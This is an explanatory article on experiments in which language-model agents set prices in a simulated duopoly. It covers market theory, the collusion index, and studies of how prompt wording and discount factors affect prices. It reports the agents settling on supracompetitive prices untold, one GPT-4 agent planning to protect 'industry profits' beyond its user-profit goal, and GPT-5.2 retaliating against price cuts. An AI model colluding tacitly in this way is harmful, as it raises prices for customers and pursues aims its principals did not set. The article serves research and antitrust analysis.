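# Prompt and framing sensitivity in language-model pricing experiments

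## The simulated market and how collusion is scored in it

Language-model pricing experiments are simulations in which researchers have large language models set prices for competing firms and record where those prices settle. They are part of a wider debate about algorithmic pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues noted in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that firms increasingly leave prices to software, while antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements between competitors. Programs that arrive at high prices on their own might therefore hurt customers without breaking any rule.

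Language models add something new to this debate because they take instructions in ordinary prose. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of two rival firms and told it to maximise long-run profit. Prices settled above the competitive level, and were much higher under one wording of the instruction than under another. This has some practical relevance because, as Fish and colleagues note, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

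### What a pricing agent receives and returns

A pricing agent is a language model that sets one firm's price in each period, or round of price setting. A run is one simulated market from start to finish, which lasted 300 periods in the GPT-4 experiment. The model has no memory between calls, so the researchers' program assembles a new prompt for every decision.

That prompt opens with the prompt prefix, which sets the goal of maximising the user's profit in the long run through pricing. It then gives the firm's cost per unit and a price ceiling, worded as the most any customer would pay. The agent's notes from the previous period follow, in two files named PLANS and INSIGHTS. The next part is a market history of up to 100 periods, with the agent's price, sales and profit and the rival's price. The prompt ends with a reply template, in which the agent fills in its observations, new contents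 for both files and, last, its price as a single number.

The ceiling is meant to deter high prices, though a few of the simulated customers would buy at any price. Fish and colleagues set it at about 2.34 times the monopoly price, so an agent with a cost of 1 is given a ceiling of 4.51. The prompt does not include the formula that turns prices into sales or say that the rival is a computer program. The two agents can communicate only through the prices they set.

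Fish and colleagues print a sample prompt from the tenth period of one run. In the first period, the agent charged 1.50 while its rival charged 3.75, and the agent sold 88 units. By the ninth, both firms were charging 1.80. In its notes, the agent recommended staying slightly below the competitor and warned against dropping the price very low. Keeping such notes affected the outcome when GPT-4 was the only seller. All 12 runs settled on the monopoly price if the agent kept its notes, but only 6 of 12 did if the researchers erased both note files every period.

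Two experiments can give a model the same instructions in different places, which matters when comparing them. Chat models take a system prompt, meant for standing instructions, and a user message, meant for the current request. Many developers train their models to give the system prompt more authority. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses both the system prompt and the user message. The system prompt holds the goal, the cost and the price limits and stays fixed for the whole run, while the user message contains the agent's last notes and a table of the past 20 periods. Fish and colleagues sent everything in their main GPT-4 runs as one user message, then moved the prompt prefix into the system prompt for some later experiments.

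### The market and its two benchmark prices

Economists call the market a repeated Bertrand duopoly with logit demand. "Bertrand" means that the firms compete by naming prices, which both do at the same moment each period. Customers then divide themselves among firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = β · exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [ exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

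units and earns a profit of

π₁ = (p₁ − c) · q₁.

Firm 2's formulas mirror these. The quality of each product is a = 2, the appeal of buying nothing is a₀ = 0, and each unit costs c = 1 to make. The parameter μ = 0.25 governs how alike the products are. When μ is smaller, more customers switch if one firm becomes slightly cheaper. The last parameter, β = 100, only changes the scale. Fish and colleagues included it because they thought "80.4 units" a more natural figure for a language model than 0.804. They also multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model reacts to particular numbers, and then divided the results by the same factor.

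The market and nearly all its parameters come from Calvano and colleagues, who built it for Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that takes no written instructions. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every combination of last period's prices and a price it might charge next, 3,375 entries in the baseline version. Each period it usually picks the price with the best entry and sometimes a random one, then adjusts that entry based on the profit it earned. At a mid-range setting, two such algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods before their behaviour stopped changing. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm. That objection has less force against a language model, which is already trained and finishes its run in 300 periods.

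This market has two benchmark prices. The Nash price, the competitive benchmark, is the price at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single period. The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives both.

Take the Nash price first. Raising a price slightly earns the firm more on each unit it still sells and costs it some customers. With logit demand, these effects cancel out when

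p = c + μ/(1 − s),

where s is the firm's share of all customers. Since s itself depends on the price, one solves the equation by trial. Suppose both firms charge 1.50. Each then has a share of 0.468, and the right-hand side comes to 1.470. Using 1.470 as the new guess gives 1.473, and further rounds leave that figure unchanged. At 1.473 each firm sells 47.1 units with a margin of 0.473 on each, for a profit of 22.29.

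An owner of both firms would not mind when a customer moves from one to the other. Only customers who stop buying altogether are a loss, so the share of non-buyers, 1 − 2s, replaces 1 − s:

p = c + μ/(1 − 2s).

The solution is about 1.925, which some papers give as 1.92. At this price, exp((2 − 1.925)/0.25) is 1.350, so each firm's share is 1.350/3.700, or 0.365. The share of non-buyers is then 0.270, and 1 + 0.25/0.270 equals 1.925, which confirms the solution. Each firm sells 36.5 units and earns 33.75, about 50% more than at the Nash price.

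Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive in this duopoly, but the benchmarks change with the number of firms. In Lee's four-firm version, the Nash price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05.

### Why a high price is hard to hold, and what can hold it

Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and firm 1 considers cutting its price to 1.60. Firm 1's term in the demand formula rises from 1.35 to 4.95, the rival's stays at 1.35, and firm 1's share becomes 4.95/7.30, or 68 percent. With a margin of 0.60, firm 1 earns about 40.7. The rival keeps 18.5 customers and earns about 17.1, less than it would at the Nash price.

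| Prices | Units sold, firm 1 / firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 / firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.473 (Nash) | 47.1 / 47.1 | 22.29 / 22.29 |
| Both at 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 / 36.5 | 33.75 / 33.75 |
| Firm 1 at 1.60, firm 2 at 1.925 | 67.8 / 18.5 | 40.7 / 17.1 |

In a one-period market, it would make sense for each firm to cut its price, and the best reply to each cut would be another cut, until both firms charged 1.473. The incentive to cut is stronger with four firms. Lee calculates that one firm raises its profit by about 70 percent if it cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals hold the monopoly price.

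Repetition changes the sum. Imagine that each firm intends to charge 1.925 for as long as the other does, and to charge 1.473 forever after any cut. A firm that cuts to 1.60 gains about 7 in the first period. From then on it loses about 11.5 in every period, the difference between 33.75 and 22.29. Whether the cut pays depends on patience, which economists express as a discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period. The most profitable cut is in fact to about 1.66, which earns 41.2, so holding the high price is worthwhile if

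δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for this strategy at about 40 percent. The threat also works only if the firms expect future periods in which it could be carried out. If both firms knew which period was the last, neither could expect punishment for a price cut in that period, so both would cut. A cut in the period before would then bring no additional punishment, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first period. Lee tells the agents that the number of rounds is unknown, and the prompt in the GPT-4 experiment does not mention a number.

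Calvano and colleagues tested whether their algorithms behaved as this theory predicts. With δ at 0.95, the algorithms captured over 80 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. With δ at 0.35, they captured 16 percent, some of which was due to rounding because they could charge only 15 different prices. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also made only modest gains. A language-model agent has the phrase "in the long run" in its prompt instead of a δ in its code, and only an experiment can establish how much patience that phrase conveys.

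### Tacit collusion and algorithmic collusion

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without agreement or communication, classically because each expects the others to punish a price cut. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes it from a legal perspective as companies coordinating prices by watching and matching one another. The practice is lawful because courts have no workable rule against it, but Sethi argues that the reasons for tolerating it among people do not apply to algorithms.

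Economists treat the punishment as an essential part of collusion. Calvano and colleagues insist that high prices alone do not prove collusion, and cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak as an example. In that study, Q-learning firms that chose quantities instead of prices restricted their output, which Waltman and Kaymak called collusion. But the firms restricted output even more when their algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Threats could not have worked on such algorithms, so they had probably just failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

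Much of the work on language models uses a looser definition. In 2024, Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn thought it was too early to define algorithmic collusion precisely, and proposed using the term whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. Fish and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition. It doesn't require threats or any other strategy, so two agents that overcharge because they are bad at setting prices would qualify.

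Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks this kind of breadth is a mistake. The dispute concerns a result by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, which Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains for general readers. One seller draws its prices at random, often very high ones, and never reacts to its competitor. The other uses a standard learning algorithm, which responds by raising its own price. Customers pay high prices, although neither seller threatens the other, and neither would profit from switching to another method. Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* that this is not collusion, because one seller behaves non-competitively and the other competitively.

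The part of the broad definition about human design needs care when an experiment varies the instructions, because a person wrote all of them. Fish and colleagues address this by noting that their prompts don't suggest colluding, retaliating against a low price or avoiding a price war. That seems a fair reading of their prompts, but the same argument is harder to make when a researcher searches for the wording that yields the highest price.

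### The collusion index

To compare markets, researchers place the observed profit on a scale between the two benchmarks. The collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues introduced for this market as the "average profit gain", is

Δ = (observed profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

A value of 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is full collusion. The ninth period of the sample run gives an example. Both firms charged 1.80, and each sold 40.83 units and earned 32.66. So

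Δ = (32.66 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 10.37 / 11.46 ≈ 0.90.

Researchers average over many periods, commonly the last 50 of a run, so that early experimentation does not distort the score. The Q-learning algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings Calvano and colleagues tried.

Garra uses the same symbol, Δ, for an index based on prices instead of profits. For the period just described, that index is (1.80 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or 0.72. Both figures are correct, but the profit index approaches 1 well before the price index does because profit changes very little near the monopoly price. When both firms charge 1.80, each earns only about 3 percent less than the monopoly profit. Values of Δ from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

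The price and profit indices give opposite results when prices rise far enough above the monopoly level. If both firms charge more than about 2.35, they lose so many customers that profit falls below the Nash level. The profit index then turns negative, just as it does when firms price below 1.473, while the price index would be near 2. Lee reports both indices for this reason, and found this problem in markets of GPT-5-nano agents, which captured none of the collusive profit because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

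Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Δ is a valid measure of collusion only to the extent that high profits in this market come from what people mean by collusion, rather than from agents failing to find a profitable price cut.

A result is reproducible if others can obtain it, either with the same materials or with new models and settings. Garra tested the second kind of reproducibility by running Fish and colleagues' prompts unchanged on DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4.

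## Why the two instructions led to different prices

Fish and colleagues ran their GPT-4 duopoly 21 times with each of two prompt prefixes, P1 and P2. Both set the goal of long-run profit, but P1 warns against undermining profitability, while P2 invites risky or aggressive prices and mentions that undercutting usually leads to more sales. Pairs of agents with P1 earned close to the monopoly profit. Pairs with P2 settled at an average price of 1.689, about halfway between the Nash price and the monopoly price.

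Both P1 and P2 agents evidently had the information that lower prices attract customers, so a lack of it does not seem to explain the different prices. Fish and colleagues tested for this because Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had shown that this information can greatly affect Q-learning algorithms. They set up new agents with no market history and asked them whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. Agents with either prefix answered yes 20 times out of 20. The P2 prefix may still give the fact more weight by repeating it at the top of every prompt.

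Fish and colleagues instead examined fear of punishment, which sustains tacit collusion in the classic account. If P1 makes agents worry more about starting a price war than P2 does, agents given P1 should set higher prices. To test this, the researchers studied the agents' notes, altered the notes to see whether prices changed, and measured how closely each agent's price followed its rival's.

### What the agents wrote

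The agents' PLANS files from the 42 runs contain 88,419 sentences, about three and a half per agent per period. Fish and colleagues selected the 239 containing "price war" or "pricing war", and then had to determine whether each one favored or opposed a price war.

They used an embedding model, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (here 3,072) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They wrote four short sentences about avoiding price wars and four about starting them, and combined each group's lists into a single reference list. A sentence from an agent's plan counts as avoidant if its list is closer to the first reference than to the second. They tested the method on 14 sentences of known meaning, and it sorted all of them correctly, but eight of those had been used to build the reference lists, so only six were new. The method also has no category for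 neutral plans, such as one P2 agent's plan to hold its price at around $10 in a price war and watch the competitor's next move.

Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to avoidance, and 60.4 percent of those came from P1 runs. Since P1 runs supplied only 49.0 percent of all plan sentences, avoidant sentences were about 1.6 times as common in P1 plans as in P2 plans. In period 23 of one run, a P1 agent wrote: "Avoid deep price cuts that could spark price wars and potentially hurt industry profits." This concern for industry profits goes beyond the agent's instructions, which were to care only about the user's profit. However, only one plan sentence in 370 mentions a price war, so a difference in how often agents write such sentences can hardly account on its own for a large difference in price.

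Fish and colleagues also analysed the plans as a whole. They compressed each sentence's list of 3,072 numbers to 20, which preserved half of the variation between sentences, and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the sentences into 20 clusters. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then labelled each cluster with a four-word summary of the ten sentences nearest its centre. The cluster most typical of P2 was "Continue undercutting competitor's price", and the one most typical of P1 was about keeping prices within a range that had proved profitable. More generally, P2 plans contained more about exploring prices and undercutting the competitor, while P1 plans contained more about holding prices and reacting to the competitor. Some clusters have little to do with pricing, such as one made up of proposals to reduce production costs, which the agents cannot do.

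The clusters may exaggerate the difference in conduct, because agents borrow words from their instructions. P2 recommends "aggressive options for data-gathering purposes", and one P2 plan proposes "aggressive undercutting as a means of further data collection". Of the 20 sentences Fish and colleagues print from the undercutting cluster, 16 come from P2 runs. But another cluster, about staying slightly below the competitor's price, describes much the same conduct in milder words, and 11 of its 20 printed sentences come from P1 runs. So P1 agents also planned to undercut, and the plans alone can't establish how much of the difference in vocabulary is reflected in prices.

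Garra repeated the text analysis on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the contrast again. Of the 1,610 price-war sentences, 73.5 percent of the avoidant ones came from P1 runs, and 69.7 percent of those closer to starting a war came from P2 runs. These percentages imply that only a little over half of the sentences were avoidant, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4. Garra used a different embedding model this time, and cautions that many of the "start" sentences discuss an aggressive response or prepare for a price war without recommending one. The contrast was sharper in the clusters. The cluster most typical of P1 was almost nine times as common under P1 as under P2, and was about cooperative pricing, stability and mutual optimisation. The clusters typical of P2 were about testing prices and keeping up sales volume.

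### Changing the plan to see whether the price changes

An agent's plan can sound cautious without affecting the price the agent then sets. Several studies have found that language models' explanations of their own behaviour can be misleading, so Fish and colleagues devised an experiment they call implantation. They return to an earlier point in the simulation and change one agent's plan, which would be impossible in a real market.

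The researchers reset a finished run to just before a period from 2 to 13 and replaced one agent's plans with one of three sentences expressing concern about a price war. They also erased the agent's INSIGHTS file, because its contents might contradict the new plan, but left the prefix and market history unchanged. The agent then set a price, and the researchers compared it with the price from the same period of the original run. They did this for both agents in all 42 runs and at all 12 starting points, collecting 1,008 prices per sentence and 3,024 in total. In a second experiment, they implanted four sentences about undercutting, two from P1 plans and two from P2 plans, and collected 4,032 prices.

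| Implanted plan | Change in price, all runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercutting the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Distance between the two | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Each sentence moved prices in the recommended direction. Fish and colleagues interpret the unequal sizes of the effects as a sign of what each prefix had already done. If P1 agents were already avoiding price wars, a sentence recommending this would change little, and its effect on P1 runs was only a third of its effect on P2 runs. Likewise, a sentence about undercutting would change little for P2 agents already inclined to undercut. On this reading, P1 agents avoid price wars mostly without writing about it, which would explain how a worry that appears in so few sentences could still affect prices.

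The implant adds a sentence but also removes everything else the agent had written down, which could also explain the unequal effects. If each sentence had the same effect under both prefixes, and losing the old notes brought P1 and P2 prices about 0.03 closer together, the price-war sentences would appear to work better on P2 runs and the undercutting sentences better on P1 runs, as in the table. Part of the gap between the prompts would then come from the agents' accumulated notes rather than from how they read the prefix at each decision.

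The bottom row of the table avoids this problem because both experiments remove the old notes, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the effect of removing them. The remaining difference, between a cautious plan and an aggressive one, is nearly the same under P1 (0.070) as under P2 (0.083). This is good evidence that GPT-4's plans influence its prices. The evidence that each prefix carries its own disposition is weaker. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their measured effect combines several changes. Losing the INSIGHTS file may not matter much, since GPT-4 still found the monopoly price in all 12 runs without it when it was the only seller. Testing duopoly agents with blank notes and no new sentence would show how much the lost plans matter.

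The effects are also small. A rise of 0.039 is about 4 percent of the monopoly markup, which is the 0.925 difference between the monopoly price and the cost (Fish and colleagues put the rise at approximately 5 percent). The gap between P1 and P2 prices at the end of a run is several times larger. P2 prices averaged 1.689, and P1 profits suggest that P1 prices averaged close to the monopoly price of 1.925, which would make the gap somewhat over 0.2.

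That comparison is somewhat biased against the explanation, because implantation changes one agent's price in one early period, whereas the gap had 300 periods to develop. A slightly higher price gives the rival room to charge more, and the agents later see both prices in their history. Running the market for 50 periods after each implant would show whether the effect grows or fades. Fish and colleagues conclude only that concern about price wars partly explains the high prices.

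### Whether agents punish price cuts

Worrying about price wars makes sense if price cuts really do provoke them. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of this in the prices from the original runs, using a linear regression, a method that finds the weights with which some quantities best predict another:

price now = constant + b₁ · (own last price) + b₂ · (rival's last price) + error.

The weight b₂ measures how far an agent follows its rival. If b₂ is 0.10 and the rival cuts its price by 0.50, the agent's next price tends to be 0.05 lower. The weight b₁ measures persistence, or how much of a departure from the agent's usual price remains one period later. Each firm in each run has its own constant, so the weights reflect price movements within a run, not differences in average price between runs. The data come from periods 101 to 300, after the initial exploration. Garra applied the same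 method to DeepSeek-V3.1. Standard errors, which indicate the uncertainty of each estimate, are in brackets.

| Source, model and prompt | Own last price (b₁) | Rival's last price (b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4, P1 | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.103 (0.046) |
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4, P2 | 0.280 (0.083) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.919 (0.037) | 0.077 (0.034) |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.829 (0.040) | 0.165 (0.040) |

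For GPT-4, a price cut of 0.20 by the rival is associated with a cut in the agent's own price of about 0.02 under P1 and 0.004 under P2. About half of the P1 cut remains one period later and a quarter the period after that, while the P2 cut disappears faster. Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, and that P1 agents do so more strongly and for longer. This would fit with the sentences about price wars in P1 plans.

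This conclusion has only modest support. Last period's prices explain 21 percent of the variation in P1 prices and 8 percent in P2 prices, so the regression leaves most of the variation unexplained. The responses to the rival differ by 0.081 between the two prompts, but this difference is also uncertain. Since the estimates come from separate runs, its standard error is √(0.046² + 0.013²), or about 0.048. The difference is 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of about 2.

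A reaction this weak would not deter a price cut either. If both firms charge 1.925, the most profitable one-period cut is to 1.66, which gains the firm that makes it about 7.4. If the rival reacts as the P1 weights predict, it lowers its price by 0.027 in the next period, by 0.013 in the one after, and so on. The first firm, back at 1.925, loses about 2.6 in total from these reactions, roughly a third of what it gained. The weights describe average movements late in a run, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than they predict, though the regression provides no evidence that it would.

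A more basic difficulty is that firms follow a rival's price down for reasons other than punishment. When the rival becomes cheaper, a firm loses customers and its own most profitable price falls, even if it cares only about the current period. In this market the best reply to a rival's price of 1.925 is 1.66, and the best reply to 1.60 is 1.53. A firm that always gave the best reply would therefore lower its price by about 0.41 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate a range of 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. Both GPT-4 responses are well below this range, so a purely competitive firm would react to its rival more than these agents did.

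Tran and Yu also tested the regression on agents that had no reason to punish. They ran Fish and colleagues' protocol on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, but gave it a goal in which only the current period counts. The estimated response to the rival was still positive, at 0.21.

Garra's results further weaken the link between punishment and high prices. P1 also led to higher prices in DeepSeek-V3.1, but there the P2 agents responded more strongly to their rivals, the opposite of the GPT-4 result. The difference is again about 1.7 standard errors. Garra suspected that prices had mostly stopped moving by the later periods, and repeated the regression on periods 2 to 150. The responses were larger, and still stronger under P2 (0.526) than under P1 (0.329). If stronger punishment kept P1 prices high, one would expect P1 agents to react more.

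In another of Garra's experiments, the program deducted a penalty for overpricing from the firms' profits without telling the agents. P1 prices fell close to the Nash price, but the response to the rival was 0.434, compared with 0.169 in the corresponding runs without the penalty. Garra therefore warns against treating a positive response as collusive punishment, since it may only mean that both firms are adjusting around a lower price.

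Tran and Yu ran a more direct test. They copied a running market, lowered one agent's price by 10 percent in the copy, and compared the rival's later prices in the two versions. Both versions used the same random seeds so that, as far as possible, only the cut differed. Of the nine prompted pricing agents they tested, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It lowered its price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, where the best reply would have been 0.37, and it did not retaliate when its goal covered only the current period. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. The models with public weights did so in up to 16 percent of theirs but did not retaliate, so these mentions are a poor predictor of whether an agent will retaliate.

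Even a forced price cut can give misleading results. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) discusses the same kind of test in Q-learning, where the rival's price falls after the cut and both prices then recover. Earlier work cited there found that this pattern, which economists have often read as punishment followed by forgiveness, can also come from strategies that contain no reward-punishment scheme. It also found that a systematic test would have to try every possible deviation by each firm. This is feasible with two possible prices but already infeasible with 15, and a language model can name any price.

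The main gap in the evidence on the difference between P1 and P2 is that Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4 and gave GPT-5.2 only the P1 prefix. An experiment that forced the same price cut on P1 and P2 agents of a single model, from the same starting prices, would show whether the wording changes how the agents react.

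## Telling agents how much to value future profit

P1 and P2 give the agent different advice but the same goal of long-run profit. Two teams changed the goal by telling agents how much future profit should count. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, and prices barely changed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave agents a number for the value of future profit, and changing that number moved prices from the competitive level to 22 percent above it. The theory of tacit collusion helps reconcile these results because it predicts how impatient a firm must be before it should give up a high price.

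### How much patience a high price needs

Economists call the threat to charge the Nash price forever after any cut "grim trigger". The threshold of about 0.39 that it sets for the monopoly price is one case of a general condition. Let H be a firm's profit per period at the high price, D its profit in the period when it makes the most profitable cut, and N its profit at the Nash price. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the high price is worth

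H + δH + δ²H + … = H / (1 − δ).

Cutting the price brings D once and N in every later period, which is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ).

The high price holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − N).

Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and each earns 32.66 per period. A firm's most profitable price cut is to 1.61, which raises its profit to 36.36 for one period, a gain of 3.70. It then earns 22.29 in every later period. The threshold is the gain divided by the difference between 36.36 and 22.29, which is 3.70 / 14.07, or 0.26. A firm will therefore hold its price if a unit of profit next period is worth at least 26 percent of a unit now.

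| Price both firms charge | Profit each (H) | Best cut | Profit from the cut (D) | Lowest δ that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.689 | 30.11 | 1.57 | 31.67 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 32.66 | 1.61 | 36.36 | 0.26 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 1.66 | 41.17 | 0.39 |

For a simpler market with linear demand, Keppo and colleagues prove that both firms must meet the threshold, so one impatient firm is enough to prevent collusion, and that the threshold rises with the collusive price. In their model, a firm can cut its price only to the Nash price. In the logit market, that restriction would lower the threshold for the monopoly price from 0.39 to 0.21, because it rules out the more profitable cut to 1.66.

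All of these thresholds are low. A firm that sets prices weekly and discounts future profit by 10 percent a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998, so discounting at an ordinary rate should not affect its pricing.

The condition also identifies only which prices patient firms *can* sustain. Charging 1.473 in every period is stable too, for any δ. So the theory predicts a definite price for very impatient firms and a wide range of prices for patient ones.

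### A mild preference for earlier profit

The economist Joseph Harrington suggested the first experiment to Fish and colleagues. If P2 already leads to lower prices than P1, an instruction to discount the future might lower them further. Feinberg and Husted had found such an effect with human subjects in 1993.

The new prefix, P3, is P2 with one sentence changed. P2 tells the agent that its top priority is to maximise the user's long-run profit. P3 instead sets the goal of maximising profit over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". P3 keeps the advice about risky or aggressive prices and the reminder that undercutting usually leads to more sales.

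Fish and colleagues carried out 12 runs of 300 periods in March and April 2025, using P3 for both firms. Over the last 50 periods, the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 under P2. Average profit was 28.25, against 28.62 under P2, corresponding to collusion indices of 0.52 and 0.55. Median price and profit, however, were both slightly higher under P3. The results show no sign of a fall towards the Nash price, although a change of a few cents could easily go undetected in 12 runs.

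The instruction was too mild to show that GPT-4 ignores its time horizon. Firms with a δ of 0.99 or 0.5 both prefer earlier profit to later profit, and both values are well above 0.17, the threshold for the average P2 price. An agent that followed P3 perfectly could therefore have kept its price the same. Fish and colleagues write that rational agents would be expected to respond to discounting, but this holds only if the discounting is severe enough to cross the threshold.

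The agents' notes did change. In P3 plans, 94 sentences mention a price war, and 91 of them are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A P3 plans file was 1.7 times as likely as a P2 file to discuss price wars and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them. It was even 1.2 times as likely as a P1 file to do so, though that difference could be due to chance.

Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play down its importance, may have led the model to "think" about it more. They compare this to ironic process theory in psychology, which holds that trying to suppress a thought can bring it to mind. On this account, the price hardly moved because discounting made price cuts more attractive while worry about price wars made them less attractive.

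The results don't show whether two effects cancelled out or there was no effect. The change in the notes is also small in absolute terms. About one P3 file in 77 mentions a price war, compared with about one P2 file in 131. Fish and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats every file as a separate observation. Agents see their old plans each period and have instructions to carry over what matters, so one agent that mentions a price war can repeat it in many files. A test that compared whole runs would have 12 observations on one side and 21 on the other.

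If the difference is real, it weakens an explanation that looked promising for P1 and P2. P1 agents wrote about price wars more often than P2 agents and charged more. P3 agents wrote about them at least as often as P1 agents but charged the same prices as P2 agents. Even within one model, how often an agent mentions price wars is evidently a poor guide to its price.

### A discount factor in the prompt

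Keppo and colleagues used the same market parameters but a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. This is a mid-sized model trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers could run it on their own computers. As in the GPT-4 experiment, each agent was given its previous plan and up to 100 periods of market history.

The prompt tells the agent to maximise discounted profit and lists the discount factor as a fact about the seller, next to the cost per unit. In the version printed for a market with one seller, the discount factor appears on a line labelled "Discount factor (delta)" with the value 0.95, and the prompt does not explain the term. "Patient" agents received 0.95 and "myopic" agents received 0, which means only the current period counts.

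Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing 10 times. A run ended once the gap between the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lower price for 100 periods in a row, or at period 1,000 if that never happened. They then repeated the comparison on GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, with five runs per pairing. The table shows average prices and their distance from the Nash price.

| Pair | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPT-5-mini |
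|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 (+22%) | 2.312 (+57%) |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.619 (+10%) | 1.999 (+36%) |
| Two myopic agents | 1.472 (about 0%) | 1.046 (−29%) |

The gap between the average prices of patient and myopic DeepSeek pairs was 0.329, which is far too large to be noise. The standard deviation between runs was 0.027 for patient pairs and 0.012 for myopic pairs. The agents also referred to the discount factor. One patient agent wrote in period 16 that a discount factor of 0.95 emphasized future gains, and that it wanted to avoid a ruinous price war.

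These prices may not last, because the stopping rule checks only that the two prices are close to each other and could miss a slow decline in both. Patient pairs met the rule after 195 periods on average, myopic pairs after 159 and mixed pairs after 141, so the 100-period test took up more than half of the average run in each group. Tran and Yu found that prices in two of their eight GPT-5.2 markets were still falling at period 100. Keppo and colleagues' runs agree closely with one another, which makes it less likely that they stopped at arbitrary points in a decline, but a fixed length of 300 periods would have settled the question.

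Keppo and colleagues also state that outcomes vary monotonically with the discount factor, meaning that more patience always leads to higher prices. But they report results only for discount factors of 0.95 and 0. Two values can show the direction of the effect, but not that prices rise throughout the range between them. The mixed pair doesn't add a third value because it combines the same two.

In theory, the highest price firms can sustain in this market rises as δ goes from 0 to 0.39, and beyond that they can sustain the monopoly price. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.5 should therefore make no difference to what they can sustain. If prices fell gradually over that range, the agents would probably be responding to the size of the number rather than the incentive it describes.

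#### What the mixed pairs show

A myopic firm cannot meet any of the thresholds, so Keppo and colleagues' model predicts the Nash price for a mixed pair. The actual price was 10 percent higher. They describe this result as agreeing with the theory in direction, which is fair, but the 10 percent gap needs an explanation.

Price leadership could explain why a patient firm and a myopic firm charge more than the Nash price. Suppose the myopic firm always makes the best one-period reply to the last price it saw. The patient firm then does best by charging about 1.64. Its rival replies with about 1.55, and the patient firm earns 23.7 per period, compared with 22.29 at the Nash price. The average of the two prices is about 8 percent above Nash, although neither firm threatens the other. In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.653 on average, almost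 exactly what a leader would choose. The myopic agent averaged 1.602, somewhat more than its best reply, but this cost it less than 1 percent of its profit. Their model excludes price leadership of this kind because it allows firms only two prices.

Keppo and colleagues argue from the mixed pairs that differences in time horizon disrupt coordination, so a market with varied horizons may be safer for customers. But replacing a patient agent with a myopic one also lowers the average patience in the market. The mixed DeepSeek price of 1.619 is close to 1.637, the midpoint between the two matched pairs, as one would expect if the effects of each agent's patience on price simply added together. For GPT-5-mini, the mixed price is well above the midpoint. Showing that the difference itself matters would require comparing a mixed pair with a matched pair of the same average patience.

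#### Why GPT-5-mini's prices are a warning

Keppo and colleagues interpret the GPT-5-mini results as a more extreme form of the same pattern. The ordering is the same, but the prices are hard to explain as the pursuit of discounted profit.

At a price of 1.046, the two myopic agents each earn about 2.3 per period, a tenth of the Nash profit. Either could raise its price to 1.33 and earn about 7.9 in the same period, so an agent that cared only about immediate profit would do so. The model may have fallen back on the textbook case in which firms sell identical products and competition pushes the price down to cost. The same model priced almost identically when the researchers told it not to collude, which also suggests that it took a discount factor of 0 as a cue to compete hard.

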